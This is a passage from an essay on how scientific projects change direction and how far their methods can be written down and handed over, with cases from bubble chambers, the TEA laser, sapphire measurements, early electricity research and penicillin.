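Alvarez's group developed the same instrument very differently. His colleague Frank Crawford stopped in Michigan on the way home from the 1953 meeting to learn Glaser's technique, and the group then built larger and larger hydrogen chambers, from 1.5 inches across to 72 inches long. Alvarez calculated the size of the biggest chamber from how far strange particles travel before they decay. In April 1955, when his largest working chamber measured four inches, he wrote a prospectus that also described the measuring machines and computer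 programs needed to analyse the photographs. The government gave him $2.5 million. He appointed a "chief of staff", Don Gow, to coordinate the physicists and engineers. The 72-inch chamber first ran in March 1959.

Once Glaser had shown that the principle worked, others could plan a large project around it and divide the labour. The engineers wrote up their solutions in notes that filled three feet of shelf and sent copies to other laboratories, which Alvarez thinks saved them several million dollars. Glaser's theory gave the right operating temperature for hydrogen, xenon and many other liquids, even though its account of how bubbles form was wrong.

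But Alvarez and Gow stayed with the project for years and kept revising their plans. Alvarez decided to give the big chamber only one window, although nobody knew how to light and photograph the bubbles through the same glass. He and the camera designer discussed the problem at least once a week for over a year, while others were already making the parts. They found an answer barely in time. Alvarez thought the chamber might still have been unfinished a decade later if they had waited to solve everything on paper. One of the measuring machines took three attempts between 1956 and 1963.

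Some of the most useful surprises came to technicians with narrow jobs. Glaser had insisted on perfectly clean, smooth glass because any scratch or joint would start the liquid boiling. John Wood, a technician, could not keep his hydrogen from boiling for long, but his photographs still showed good tracks. Boiling at the walls did no harm if the chamber expanded quickly. Another technician, Pete Schwemin, immediately built a metal chamber with windows sealed by gaskets, which made large chambers possible. Alvarez ranks Wood's observation second only to Glaser's discovery of the tracks. Technicians in Alvarez's group ran much of the development themselves and published it under their own names, so Wood and Schwemin were free to act on what they saw.

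In 1956 the physicists made another discovery while looking through film from the ten-inch chamber. They were recording only strange particles, but they kept noticing a negative particle that stopped and a muon, a heavy relative of the electron, that started from nearly the same place. The muon tracks were all about the same length. Sometimes a gap of a few millimetres separated the two tracks, and the physicists had been ignoring these cases because they took the particles to be unrelated. An astrophysicist suggested over dinner with one of the group that nuclear fusion might be responsible. This was correct. A muon could hold two hydrogen nuclei so close together that they fused and ejected the muon.

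Alvarez attributes this accident partly to a poor beam, which let in many unwanted particles, and partly to the physicists examining the film themselves. Laboratories later gave this job to professional scanners trained to pick out "interesting events". Scanners with a list drawn up in 1956 would have had no reason to report these tracks. In his Nobel lecture, Glaser hoped for a machine that would recognise all the known processes and ring a bell for a physicist when an event matched none of them. That would help with events that look unfamiliar, but the tracks with gaps had looked like two familiar events.

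### Other studies at the bench, and objections to Pickering

Pickering's interest in how research unfolds over time came partly from sociologists and anthropologists who had observed laboratories since the 1970s. Bruno Latour spent nearly two years among hormone researchers in California, and he and Steve Woolgar described how false starts and local circumstances disappeared from the account as a finding became an accepted fact. Karin Knorr Cetina, who observed scientists working on plant proteins, called them tinkerers because they took their aims partly from the equipment and materials within reach. Michael Lynch recorded neuroscientists deciding at the bench whether an odd feature was real or produced by their tissue preparation, and so what was worth doing next. These studies document changes of direction that published papers leave out, but they describe a few laboratories in depth and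 do not give a rate comparable to Dunbar's.

Other sociologists objected to the role that Pickering and his allies gave the apparatus. Pickering treats the bubble chamber as an agent, meaning that it does things nobody controls, though he does not credit it with intentions. Harry Collins and Steven Yearley argued in 1992 that this approach leaves sociologists with a dilemma. They can study what scientists say about the chamber, but then they are still studying people. If they instead describe what the chamber itself does, they have to take the physicists' word for it, since only physicists have the instruments to find out.

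Latour and Michel Callon replied that there were more than two choices, since one could follow people and things as characters in a text without deciding beforehand which were real and which were social inventions. Pickering thought this turned attention from the machines back to words. He answered instead that while the work is going on, the physicists don't know what the chamber will do either. A sociologist can record that the trigger failed, and that Glaser then explained why, without using the later explanation to account for the earlier failure. That works as a rule for writing history, but it doesn't show that the failure was unforeseeable. Before building the triggers, someone could have calculated how long the trail lasts and might have predicted the failure.

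Another worry is that the bubble chamber may not be a typical case. Pickering says he chose it because it was historically important, had an interesting social side, and was already the subject of an excellent history. In a 1995 book of the same title, he added the search for the quark, a new number system in mathematics, and the arrival of computer-controlled machine tools in industry. Others have since applied his idea in fields from geography to software engineering, in the collection *The Mangle in Practice* (2009). These additions suggest that the pattern isn't limited to particle physics, but they can't show how often it occurs, because a scholar looking for illustrations has little reason to write up a project that went according to plan.

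## A laser and a sapphire crystal that written instructions could not reproduce

Alvarez's engineers wrote up what they had learned, and other laboratories saved money by reading their notes. Written notes don't always work so well. In the 1950s the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that scientists depend on tacit knowledge, which is know-how they use but have not put into words, and perhaps cannot. Cyclists, for instance, can rarely explain how they balance. If much of a scientist's skill is like this, the written record leaves out part of what others need to repeat the work. Harry Collins, the sociologist who objected to Pickering, studied this problem by following laboratories that tried to copy a new laser and a difficult measurement after others had succeeded.

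### Who could build the TEA laser

A gas laser gets its energy from an electric discharge, which has to spread evenly through the gas. In the late 1960s many laboratories wanted to raise the gas pressure to get a more powerful beam, but above a few thousandths of an atmosphere the discharge usually collapses into an arc, like a small bolt of lightning. In 1968 a Canadian defence laboratory prevented this by sending the discharge across the laser instead of along it, in pulses too short for an arc to form. It kept the work secret for two years, then announced the "transversely excited atmospheric pressure" laser, or TEA laser, in 1970.

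In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Five were university departments and two belonged to the government. He later interviewed people at the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he reports that nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone. Several had tried, some using unpublished reports as well as journal articles. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one.

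In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins described one thing the readers missed. A large capacitor stores the charge for each pulse, and a lead carries it to the laser's top electrode. A circuit diagram shows the lead as a line, but the line's length doesn't indicate how long the lead should be. Someone working from the diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench and run a lead up to the electrode. Someone who had visited a working laser would have seen a complicated metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, and would have built one too.

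The frame matters because a longer lead has more inductance, which opposes sudden changes in current. A capacitor discharges through such a circuit in a time roughly proportional to √(LC), where L is the inductance and C is the capacitance. If the lead accounts for most of the inductance, making it four times as long makes the pulse last about twice as long. The longer pulse gives an arc time to form, so the builder could follow the diagram correctly and still have a laser that did not work.

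The experts often did not know what mattered either. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory learned only from experience that another group's laser depended on its transformer's inductance, which everyone then thought unimportant. One developer had four conflicting theories of how his laser worked. He and his colleagues had added a row of wires to make the electric field less even, and the laser improved, but for a different reason. The improvement became the basis of a new design. Their goal had stayed the same, but they had noticed that their method was working differently than planned.

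Instructions could also be too strict. One laboratory supplied equations for the curved surface of the electrodes and gave the impression that the surface had to be machined very precisely. A group that tried to do this could not overcome the difficulties. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

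Collins later called this "a very clean result" in *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (2018), an interview with Marcelo Fetz, because everyone with a working laser had spent time with people who already had one. But there were only a dozen laboratories, and they had chosen whether to visit another laboratory or work from written sources. Those with good contacts may also have had other advantages. Collins acknowledged that a new experimental field suited his argument unusually well. Contact was not sufficient, since many attempts failed after a visit. It may not have been strictly necessary either, since one British and one French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with the later design.

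### Why Moscow's sapphire measurements went unrepeated

Collins's second case lasted much longer. A crystal set vibrating rings like a bell, and its quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly the ringing fades. Q is 2π times the energy stored in the vibration, divided by the energy lost in each cycle. The vibration takes Q × 0.693/(πf) seconds to shrink to half its size, where f is the number of vibrations per second.

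Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University reported Qs of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature. A crystal with that Q, vibrating about 40,000 times per second, takes 37 minutes to lose half its amplitude. For some 20 years nobody outside Moscow measured a Q above about 50 million, at which the same loss takes less than five minutes. Physicists at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow wanted to know who was right because they needed a mirror material for detecting gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space. A mirror with a high Q vibrates in a very narrow band of frequencies, so its own vibrations are less likely to hide the signal.

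Collins (2001) explains in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* that a false low reading is much easier to get than a false high one, because energy can leak out of the crystal in many ways but very little can put energy in at exactly the right frequency. The Russian figures were therefore unlikely to be an accident. Western physicists still could not tell whether the Russians had a better technique or just better crystals, perhaps grown for military use. The Cold War had also left these physicists with few personal contacts in Moscow.

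To measure Q, the experimenter hangs a small cylinder of sapphire in a loop of thread, clamps the ends of the thread above it and pumps out the air. An electric field sets the crystal ringing, and a laser tracks the vibration as it dies away. The crystal loses energy to any remaining air, to the clamp and to the thread. It loses more if the thread vibrates at a frequency close to the crystal's.

The Glasgow group had hung the crystal on steel piano wire with a laboratory grease, while the Russians used fine Chinese silk and pork fat. The thread sticks and slips on the crystal if there is too little grease, and the crystal wobbles if there is too much. One Russian method was to rub lard into a thicker thread, wipe it, hang the crystal in it to leave a thin ring of grease, and then hang the crystal on the silk. Another was to run the silk across the bridge of the nose or behind an ear. The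 Glasgow group adopted the ear method, found that only some people had suitable skin, and began to record in its notebooks whose grease was on which thread.

### The visits between Glasgow and Moscow

Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Nobody measured a high Q on either visit. The Glasgow scientists still came home from Moscow convinced that the Russian results were right, because they had seen how carefully the Russians worked.

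Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind. The Glasgow group spent three weeks on it and tried 20 different suspensions, but never measured a Q above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had said. The group went on trusting him, though an outsider might have taken this for an excuse. In June 1999 he returned with another crystal, and after 90 hours in the laboratory over a week, they measured a Q of over 100 million. They got a similar value from sapphire grown in America, so the Russian crystals alone could not explain the result. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

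The leader of the Glasgow group thought patience was the main thing they had learned. When several runs in a morning gave the same Q, the group had been tempted to accept it, but Checkhov would go on making tiny adjustments for days before he believed it. He also saved time by pumping out less of the air on each run until he was ready for a final measurement.

Shortly after these visits, in July 1999, an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently reproduced the Russian results using tungsten wire. The written record and enough persistence may therefore have been sufficient, although success took 20 years. By 2001 the Russians had found that sapphire had other properties that might make it less suitable for mirrors. A worker told only to reproduce the high Q would have had no reason to look for them.

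### What a better report could have supplied

Collins distinguishes five kinds of tacit knowledge that people pass on during visits like these. The simplest, which he calls concealed knowledge, is what people leave out on purpose or because a journal has no room for it. A member of the Canadian laser laboratory told him that a published article always contained enough to show that you had done the work, but never enough to let anyone else do it. A franker and longer report would solve this problem. Colleagues on the same project have less reason to keep secrets, but a worker judged only on the current task has little reason to spend an hour writing notes for the next one.

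Mismatched salience means that the expert and the learner pay attention to different things, so the expert doesn't think to mention details that the learner doesn't think to ask about. The capacitor lead seems to be an example. Another is the length of the suspension, which Checkhov kept very short so that it was less likely to vibrate in time with the crystal. The Russians had published a diagram with a very short suspension and a book that recommended pork fat, but readers could easily take the diagram as a sketch and the fat as a casual suggestion. Once somebody has found a mismatch, a better report can correct it. But a difficult experiment has countless variables, and a report that mentioned all of them would make the few that matter hard to find.

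Collins uses the term "ostensive knowledge" for what a person has to see, point at or feel. His example is the ring of grease, which one Glasgow physicist could tell by eye was slightly too thin. More words would not help much with this, but a film might. The *Nature* editorial *A little knowledge* (2014) mentions a journal that requires scientists to film their techniques for this reason.

Unrecognised knowledge is harder to report because the expert doesn't know that a particular habit matters. Nature's example is the varnish on a Stradivarius violin. An apprentice can copy the habit without either person noticing. Nobody can decide to write it down until further research shows that it is important, though a film might record it by accident.

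Collins's last kind is uncognised knowledge, such as the ability to speak grammatically without knowing how. He thought people acquired it only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation, and that some of it might never be explained. No report would supply it, but the physicists in Glasgow and Moscow already had the same scientific language from their training. Language models have since learned to write grammatically from large amounts of text, without anyone listing the rules, so written examples can sometimes pass on an ability that written instructions cannot.

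### Published methods in cancer research

Collins's cases are few and old. In 2013, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology began a much larger test, which aimed to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) report in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* that they could not plan any of the experiments from the published description without asking the original scientists questions. They needed only a few clarifications for 17 experiments, but for 99 the gaps in the description were moderate or worse.

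Most of the missing details they list were ordinary facts, such as a catalogue number, the density of the cells or how many cells to inject into a mouse. Somebody presumably knew these facts and could have written them down. The original scientists were very or extremely helpful with 41% of the experiments, and for 32% they gave no help or did not reply. One answered a request for details with "a standard procedure was used".

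The next stage is closer to Collins's problem. The project team wrote full protocols, had experts review them and often obtained the original materials, but 51 of the 76 experiments it started (67%) still needed changes after they began. In one, researchers injected mice with tumour cells that were supposed to glow, planning to start a drug when the glow reached a set level. The mice became ill but the glow never appeared. The team selected brighter cells, ran a pilot study to find a new timetable, and finished the experiment. In another experiment, too few cells took up a gene that the protocol required. New cells and advice from the original scientists did not help, and the team gave up as the costs rose.

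The project completed 50 experiments. Costs and delays stopped some of the others, so the shortfall does not measure tacit knowledge. The 51 changes do not measure it either, because cells and animals vary and an original result may have been wrong. Still, the figures show that people with a protocol approved by experts had to re-plan most of the time. Their research question was fixed, and most of their changes were to the method.

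### Instructions for robots and AI systems

Robots and AI systems also have trouble with details that a written method leaves open. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) had AI agents use public data to repeat the analyses in published astronomy papers. Of 13 papers from *Nature*, 11 left open at least one choice that an agent had to make before it could reach the published number.

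Wang and colleagues examined another paper more closely, which put the spread of a group of old stars around the centre of the Milky Way at about 2.7 kiloparsecs, or 8,800 light-years. The agents could choose the stars in three plausible ways, treat part of the sky in two ways, and apply or leave out a small correction to the measured distances. The 12 combinations gave answers from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one came close to 2.7.

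That analysis used the correction, whose size the paper had already stated. The agents had read the figure but did not see that it affected this result until they had run all 12 versions. This is very similar to the case of the pork fat, which was in print but did not look important. Wang and colleagues think an experienced astronomer might have made the connection at once, but they did not test any astronomers. The preprint also leaves the models' names blank, so it is hard to say how far the failure applies to the best current systems.

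A robot can meet the same difficulty with a simple movement. In *WetRobo*, a 2026 study of robots for biology laboratories, a neural network learned from demonstrations in one laboratory to take the cap off a container. It failed in a second laboratory, where the gripper and camera position were different. A coding agent that could try things out and rewrite its own program on the spot succeeded in both. The agent's rules then go into a text file for the next installation. Written lessons like these can help a newcomer. In *LabApprentice* (2026), one agent practised tasks in simulation and saved its skills and lessons. Fresh agents given these did better in unfamiliar scenes than agents without them. However, a simulation contains only variables that its programmers have already written down, not unrecorded ones such as grease on a thread.

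### Whether tacit knowledge is only unwritten knowledge

Some economists regard tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has yet bothered to write down. The laser supports this view, because a beginner could follow the instruction "Keep the lead short" without having met anyone who had built one.

Collins came to accept much of this. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he calls such knowledge relational, meaning it is tacit "for no deep reason", and says much of what the laser builders knew was of this kind. People can make it explicit, at least a bit at a time. He distinguishes it from two other kinds. One is bodily skill, such as cycling, which science could in principle describe. The other depends on living in a society, such as a master baker's sense of how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable, and he cannot foresee anyone putting it fully into words.

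The objection is right that people can write such details down, but a worker who is leaving has to know which ones to include. Nobody could have warned a reader about the lead before seeing that its length mattered, and the easiest way to see that was to compare a working laser with one that didn't work. The objection would be stronger if experts could list the important details in advance, but the cancer project's reviewed protocols suggest that they often can't.

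### Handing over unfinished work

Unlike most researchers, the laser builders and the Glasgow physicists knew what success would look like. A working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke. A newcomer to an unfinished project has to decide what a poor result means without knowing whether a better one is possible. Before Checkhov's visits, someone working in Glasgow for only a morning might have measured a low Q several times, reported it in good faith and left. The project's planners could then have dropped sapphire as a mirror material, although the thread was causing the low Q.

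The planner would have needed to know that threads cause this trouble, even without being able to grease one. Relying on an intermediary for such knowledge is risky. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn about the laser from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. Two failures are limited evidence, but they count against using a coordinator who only passes one worker's reports to the next.

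In the sapphire case, three weeks of shared work, spread over a year, were enough for the Glasgow physicist to manage at Stanford without Checkhov. A project could therefore change workers partway through if each overlapped with the next for long enough to work on the difficult parts together.

Where they cannot overlap, Collins recommends that scientists add to the written report how many attempts the first success took and how many a success usually takes now. In his invented example, a team needed 165 runs over 17 months the first time and later about seven runs for each new sample. With those numbers, a newcomer whose first three runs had failed would know that it was too early to give up.

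## Experiments on electricity and magnetism without a hypothesis

Unlike the Glasgow physicists, who knew which number they were trying to reach, experimenters in a new field may not know what to aim for, or even how to describe what they see. They can still run exploratory experiments, like the 30 conditions that the immunologists in Dunbar's study ran without a prediction. In *Entering New Fields* (1997), the historian Friedrich Steinle argues that such work is systematic and typical of periods when researchers lack a theory or even suitable concepts. His examples come mostly from early research on electricity, and include the experiments in the 1730s that led the French chemist Charles Dufay to replace his initial concept of electricity.

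### How Dufay came to propose two electricities

In Dufay's time, electricity meant the power of some materials, such as amber and glass, to attract small objects after being rubbed. A few experimenters had also seen repulsion. In 1672 Otto von Guericke described a feather that flew to a rubbed ball of sulphur, touched it and flew off again. Others found such effects hard to repeat, and some thought other objects nearby were attracting the feather instead.

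Dufay ran the royal botanical garden in Paris, whose collections gave him many materials to test. He began with one list of materials that became electric when he rubbed them and another of those that did not. Earlier experimenters had noticed that warmth and dryness helped, so he made his samples as warm and dry as he could. He then moved one material after another from the second list to the first, until everything he could rub had become electric except the metals. Experimenters had been extending such lists since 1600, and now they had little reason to continue.

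He then turned to repulsion. He changed the surroundings to rule out the pull of nearby objects, and the repulsion remained. He could keep a scrap of gold leaf hovering above a rubbed glass tube, but he still could not say when to expect attraction and when repulsion. He varied how he electrified the objects and how strongly, their size and material, what they rested on, the distance between them, and whether a third object was near. For a long time he found only one rule. An electrified object attracts one that is not electrified, but once the second object has picked up electricity from the first, the two repel each other. This explained Guericke's feather but did not cover objects that had received their electricity from different sources.

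The breakthrough came when Dufay held another electrified object near the hovering leaf. The leaf moved away from glass but towards copal, a hard tree resin. Dufay wrote that this disconcerted him enormously. He tried other materials and found that they fell into two groups, one behaving like glass and the other like copal. He therefore proposed two kinds of electricity, named after glass and resin. Objects with the same kind repel each other, and objects with different kinds attract. An object passes on its own kind, so the leaf had taken the glass kind from the tube. Dufay's earlier rule became a special case of the new one.

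Dufay had kept his research question but changed the terms in which he could answer it. He could also now ask which of the two electricities an object had. His work on electricity had taken about a year and a half, but others could learn the result from one sentence. By 1739 a leading Dutch textbook presented the two electricities as a finding from experience. In the 1750s Benjamin Franklin explained them as an excess and a shortage of a single fluid and renamed them positive and negative, but he kept Dufay's division.

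### How much of Dufay's work others could have shared

Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, draws four features of exploratory experimentation from Steinle's case studies. Experimenters vary many conditions systematically and look for stable rules of the form "if this, then that". They also try to build an arrangement that contains only the conditions necessary for the effect. If they cannot state the rules with their existing concepts, they revise those concepts or form new ones.

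Dufay could easily have delegated the work on his lists. An assistant could have followed instructions to warm, dry and rub each sample on one tray without knowing about the other trays.

The work on repulsion would have been harder to divide among assistants. Suppose each had varied one condition and kept the rest fixed. The assistant who varied the material of the tube would have found that glass and copal both attract the leaf, electrify it and then repel it. The assistant who added a third object, always made of glass, would have seen it repel the leaf every time. Neither would have noticed anything odd, because the decisive trial needed a glass tube and a copal object together.

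A planner could have avoided this by having every combination of conditions tested, but only if they had thought to list the third object's material separately from the tube's. Including it gives eight conditions and, with two settings for each, 2⁸ = 256 trials, which a few assistants could manage. Somebody would then have had to compare the results and decide that the exceptions called for a new concept, even though damp air or a draught might have explained them.

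### Two sets of concepts from one discovery

In July 1820 the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted announced that an electric current moves a compass needle. Researchers had looked for such an effect for 20 years, and some had declared it impossible, as Steinle recounts in *„Electrischer Conflict“ mit Potential*. Others easily repeated the experiment but struggled to describe the effect, because the needle turned to lie across the wire and seemed neither attracted nor repelled. According to Steinle's *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation* (2016), it often took half a page to describe an arrangement of a battery, a wire and a needle, including compass directions, and the description applied only to that arrangement.

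André-Marie Ampère, a professor of mathematics in Paris, formed his main concepts in about three weeks that September. Steinle found working papers unknown to earlier historians and concluded from them that Ampère had no clear research programme until the end of those weeks. Until then Ampère had been exploring, although his later accounts obscured this. He came to explain the new effects by attraction and repulsion between very short lengths of current.

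Michael Faraday, a laboratory assistant in London, entered the field a year later, when he set out to write a survey of it. He soon discovered that a wire carrying a current can be made to circle a magnet. Over the following years he developed different concepts, in which lines of force run through space and act only where they touch something. By the middle of the century physicists had two theories of electricity and magnetism whose concepts were too different to compare directly.

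Faraday was a newcomer who started from other people's publications and found an important next step. He could also run his own experiments in one of the best-equipped laboratories of his time. But the publications did not determine which concepts to form, since Faraday knew at least some of Ampère's work and still formed different ones. If a planner had asked two people to find the pattern in the same results, their answers might have led the project in different directions.

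### Brachet's change of question

Exploratory experiments can also lead to a new research question. *The Dilemma of Case Studies Resolved*, by the philosopher Richard Burian, gives the example of the Belgian biologist Jean Brachet, who began in 1927 to trace where DNA and RNA occur in embryos. Nobody yet suspected that genes were made of DNA, and the usual view was that animals had DNA and plants had RNA.

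By 1940 Brachet had a technique based on an enzyme that destroys RNA but not DNA. It let him stain the two separately in thin slices of tissue and estimate the amount and location of each. In many species, RNA declined and DNA increased as the embryo grew, so he first supposed that cells needed RNA to make DNA. He kept adding techniques and species. During the war, when he could not enter his laboratory, he made radioactive compounds in a backyard oven. By 1952 he had strong evidence that cells need plenty of RNA to make large amounts of protein. His question had shifted from where the nucleic acids were to what they did in making proteins.

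This connection appears only when someone compares cells that make a lot of protein with cells that make little, so a researcher who measured RNA in one tissue and then left could not have seen it. Brachet stayed with the subject into the 1970s, but the discovery did not depend on him alone. Torbjörn Caspersson in Stockholm independently reached the same conclusion by measuring how cells absorb ultraviolet light.

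### Tests, tuning and aimless trial

Some experiments are clearly not exploratory. Elliott's example is Arthur Eddington's eclipse observations, which tested whether stars near the sun appeared to shift by the amount Einstein's theory predicted or the amount Newton's did.

Burian describes a case that is harder to classify, because the same experiments served as both a test and an exploration. In the late 1950s François Jacob and Jacques Monod took bacteria that lacked a working gene for an enzyme that digests milk sugar, and transferred one into them. The bacteria began making the enzyme almost at once, but after about an hour something in the cell stopped them from making more. The experiments helped settle a disagreement between Jacob and Monod about whether other substances could act directly on DNA. But Burian says that some of their most important findings neither supported nor contradicted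 the theory they had started from, and opened up the study of how cells control their genes.

Tuning an instrument also involves varying many conditions, but the person doing it knows what a good result would be, as the Glasgow group did. Dufay's warming and drying of materials is a borderline case, because he was strengthening a familiar effect, as one might when adjusting an apparatus, but ended up with a rule about nearly all materials. Elliott counts instrument development as a kind of exploration because designers often vary many features without testing a theory. The difference between tuning and other exploration still matters to a planner, because someone tuning an instrument can be told beforehand when to stop.

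An experiment can lack a hypothesis without being aimless. Franklin (2005), in *Exploratory Experiments*, repeats a remark attributed to the physicist George Darwin that one should occasionally do a crazy experiment, such as blowing a trumpet at the tulips every morning. Geneticists who disable a gene of unknown function to see what happens to the organism may have no more idea of the result than Darwin had. But they choose stretches of DNA that carry the usual signs of a gene, and they can work through these one by one. If nothing happens, they have still filled in an entry in a table, whereas if the tulips did not respond, Darwin would have almost no guidance on what to try next.

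### Instruments that measure thousands of things at once

Exploration is slow when each measurement takes a day. Franklin compares two studies of yeast to show how much this matters. In the early 1980s Lynna Hereford's group studied histones, the proteins around which DNA winds. Cells make more histones before dividing, and the group wanted to know whether cells do this by varying the supply of messenger RNA, the copies of a gene from which a cell builds protein. The group used Northern blots, which measure one kind of RNA at a time and can take more than a day, and found that the supply did vary. Over about two decades, biologists using such methods identified around 100 genes whose activity rises and falls as the cell prepares to divide.

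In 1998 Paul Spellman and colleagues looked for such genes with microarrays, glass slides that carry a spot of DNA for each gene. They measured nearly all the yeast's genes at once, repeated this at successive times, and picked out some 800 from about 400,000 measurements.

Franklin calls the microarray a "wide" instrument and the Northern blot a narrow one, and she attributes the change in method to efficiency. Yeast has about 6,000 genes. With a Northern blot, a biologist choosing genes at random would find one of the 800 about every seven or eight attempts. If there had been only 100 such genes, it would have taken 60 attempts on average. Hereford's group believed there were few, so it made sense to start with a gene they had reason to suspect. A biologist with a microarray needs a hypothesis much less when choosing where to look.

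Spellman's group put its data online, and other laboratories have used it to study questions the group never thought of. In 1627 the philosopher Francis Bacon imagined a community in which some people performed experiments, others tabulated the results and others drew theories from them. Franklin thinks microarrays have brought about something like this. The people who took the measurements could leave because later researchers had all the results in the same form. This is good evidence that someone can find a pattern without having been involved in the research from the start.

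However, Spellman's group had known to look for a regular rise and fall, which a standard calculation can detect, whereas Dufay could not have told anyone to look for two electricities. *Exploratory experimentation and scientific practice* (O'Malley, 2008) discusses a more surprising discovery. Edward DeLong, Oded Béjà and their colleagues in California studied DNA from marine bacteria and found a gene for a light-absorbing protein, although nobody had suspected that these bacteria used light. The following year, researchers reported that bacteria with the protein occupied as much as 10% of the ocean's surface, according to The Scientist's *A Genomic View of Oceanic Life*. Even so, the gene belonged to a family that biologists already knew, the rhodopsins, so they already had a concept for it.

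### Whether exploration is ever free of theory

Some philosophers object that theory always guides an experiment, even when the experimenter has no hypothesis. Dufay, for example, already believed that warmth and dryness mattered. When he chose which conditions to vary, he must have left out many others that he thought irrelevant.

Franklin replies by separating background theory from a local theory about the thing under study. Spellman's group relied on much background knowledge, including the stages of cell division and the role of RNA, but had no local theory about which genes would vary. Background knowledge helps a researcher decide where to look. If she also predicts what she will find there, the result can count against her prediction. Mättig (2022), in *Classifying exploratory experimentation*, uses a similar criterion to identify three exploratory measurements at the Large Hadron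 Collider, a particle accelerator. Particle physics has very detailed theories, but none of the three measurements had a target theory.

The reply shows that exploration differs from testing, but the objection still matters for planning, because whoever lists the conditions to vary has to rely on background knowledge that may be wrong. Elliott gives an example from the study of nanoparticles, which are less than about 100 nanometres across. Toxicologists usually measure a dose by its mass, but a smaller mass of nanoparticles sometimes did as much harm as a larger one, or more, if its total surface area was greater. For spheres of the same material, a given mass has ten times the surface area when the diameter is a tenth as large. In 2005 a group led by Günter Oberdörster therefore proposed recording about 15 characteristics of the particles, including surface chemistry, electric charge and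 storage history. Laboratories can each test a few kinds of particle and pool their results, but if they had all recorded only mass, nobody could have found the effect of surface area that way.

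## Penicillin and how often discoveries are unplanned

A finding can go unused for years before someone else develops it, as happened with penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed it in London in 1928 and published what he had seen. More than ten years later, a group in Oxford that had never worked with him turned it into a medicine. Fleming's discovery was also a famous accident, and people often cite it to argue that nobody can plan research. That argument depends on how common such accidents are, which several groups have tried to measure.

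### What Fleming did with the contaminated plate

Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital, was preparing a textbook chapter on staphylococci, bacteria that often infect wounds. Before going on holiday, he left several plates of them on a bench to see how a month at room temperature would change the colonies. A mould spore, probably from a laboratory downstairs, landed on one plate. According to *Alexander Fleming*, a short biographical article, he was about to throw the plate away when he took a second look and saw a clear zone around the mould where the bacteria had disappeared.

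The clear zone depended on unusual weather. Penicillin destroys bacteria only while they are dividing. A cool spell gave the mould time to grow, and a heat wave followed, so the penicillin reached the bacteria at that stage.

Fleming had seen something similar before. *Did Alexander Fleming Deserve the Nobel Prize?* recounts how in 1921 he discovered that his nasal mucus dissolved a certain bacterium, and how he and an assistant then found the same effect in tears, skin and many other tissues. He called the substance responsible lysozyme. Others had already seen moulds stop bacteria from growing. *The virtue of innovation* mentions two British doctors who observed this 58 years before Fleming, and a book published shortly before his discovery that had a 60-page section on such effects.

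Fleming's research question changed from how staphylococci vary to what the mould was producing. He grew more of the mould, tested its extract on other bacteria and on white blood cells, and found that it did not harm healthy animals, but he did not treat infected ones with it. His 1929 paper suggested that penicillin might work as an antiseptic, but the use named in its title was isolating bacteria in the laboratory. Penicillin on a plate suppresses many common bacteria, which makes it easier to isolate a species it does not affect.

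Fleming could not purify penicillin, which was unstable. *The Discovery of Penicillin* reports that for a decade nobody made progress towards isolating it as a drug, although Fleming sent the mould to anyone who asked. Henry (2019) notes in *Etymologia* that Cecil Paine, a pathologist in Sheffield, used penicillin in 1930 to cure eye infections in newborn babies. Paine did not publish these cures, so nobody could have learned of them from the journals.

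### How the Oxford group took it up

In 1938 the biochemist Ernst Chain and Howard Florey, who headed the pathology department at Oxford, had been studying lysozyme and were planning a survey of antibacterial substances made by microbes. While reading for this survey, Chain found Alexander Fleming's paper on penicillin. He suspected that penicillin was an enzyme like lysozyme, and its instability appealed to him as a chemical problem. The department already had a culture of Fleming's mould, which it had kept for other work.

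It is hard to say when the group began aiming to make a drug. Chain and Florey both later said that treating patients was not why they started the work. But in their September 1939 application to the Medical Research Council for money, they proposed to purify penicillin for injection and test it in animals, and they mentioned its possible practical importance. Applicants have a reason to emphasise practical uses, so the application does not prove that the two men's recollections were wrong.

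The decisive result came the following spring, on 25 May 1940, when the group injected eight mice with a lethal dose of streptococci and then gave penicillin to four of them. By early the next morning, the four untreated mice were dead and the four treated mice were alive, although one treated mouse died two days later. If four of the eight would have died that night regardless of treatment, the chance that they would be the four untreated ones was 1 in 70. The group repeated the test with more mice and other bacteria, and published the results in August.

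From then on the aim was clearly to produce a medicine, and the main difficulty was making enough of it, since a person weighs about 3,000 times as much as a mouse. *Microbial Resistance Movements* reports that a policeman treated with penicillin in 1941 died because there was too little for a full course. Another lucky find partly solved the problem. Corn-steep liquor, a by-product of making starch, greatly increased the mould's output.

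Penicillin is the clearest case so far of a project that could continue without the person who started it. Chain chose a productive next step from Fleming's published paper and a living culture, and he had a better idea than Fleming of what to do with them. However, nine years passed before Chain found the paper, because nobody was responsible for returning to it, and he found it while looking for something broader. An assistant could have found it in 1930 by spending a week listing every substance known to kill bacteria, but somebody would still have had to decide that penicillin was worth two years of difficult chemistry.

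The Oxford project also had one person who kept re-planning it. Florey led it from the first extracts to the first patients and moved his staff to new jobs as the obstacles changed. One long written report and a culture were enough to carry the work from London to Oxford, but that is weak evidence that the project could have changed hands every few days.

### Four kinds of serendipity

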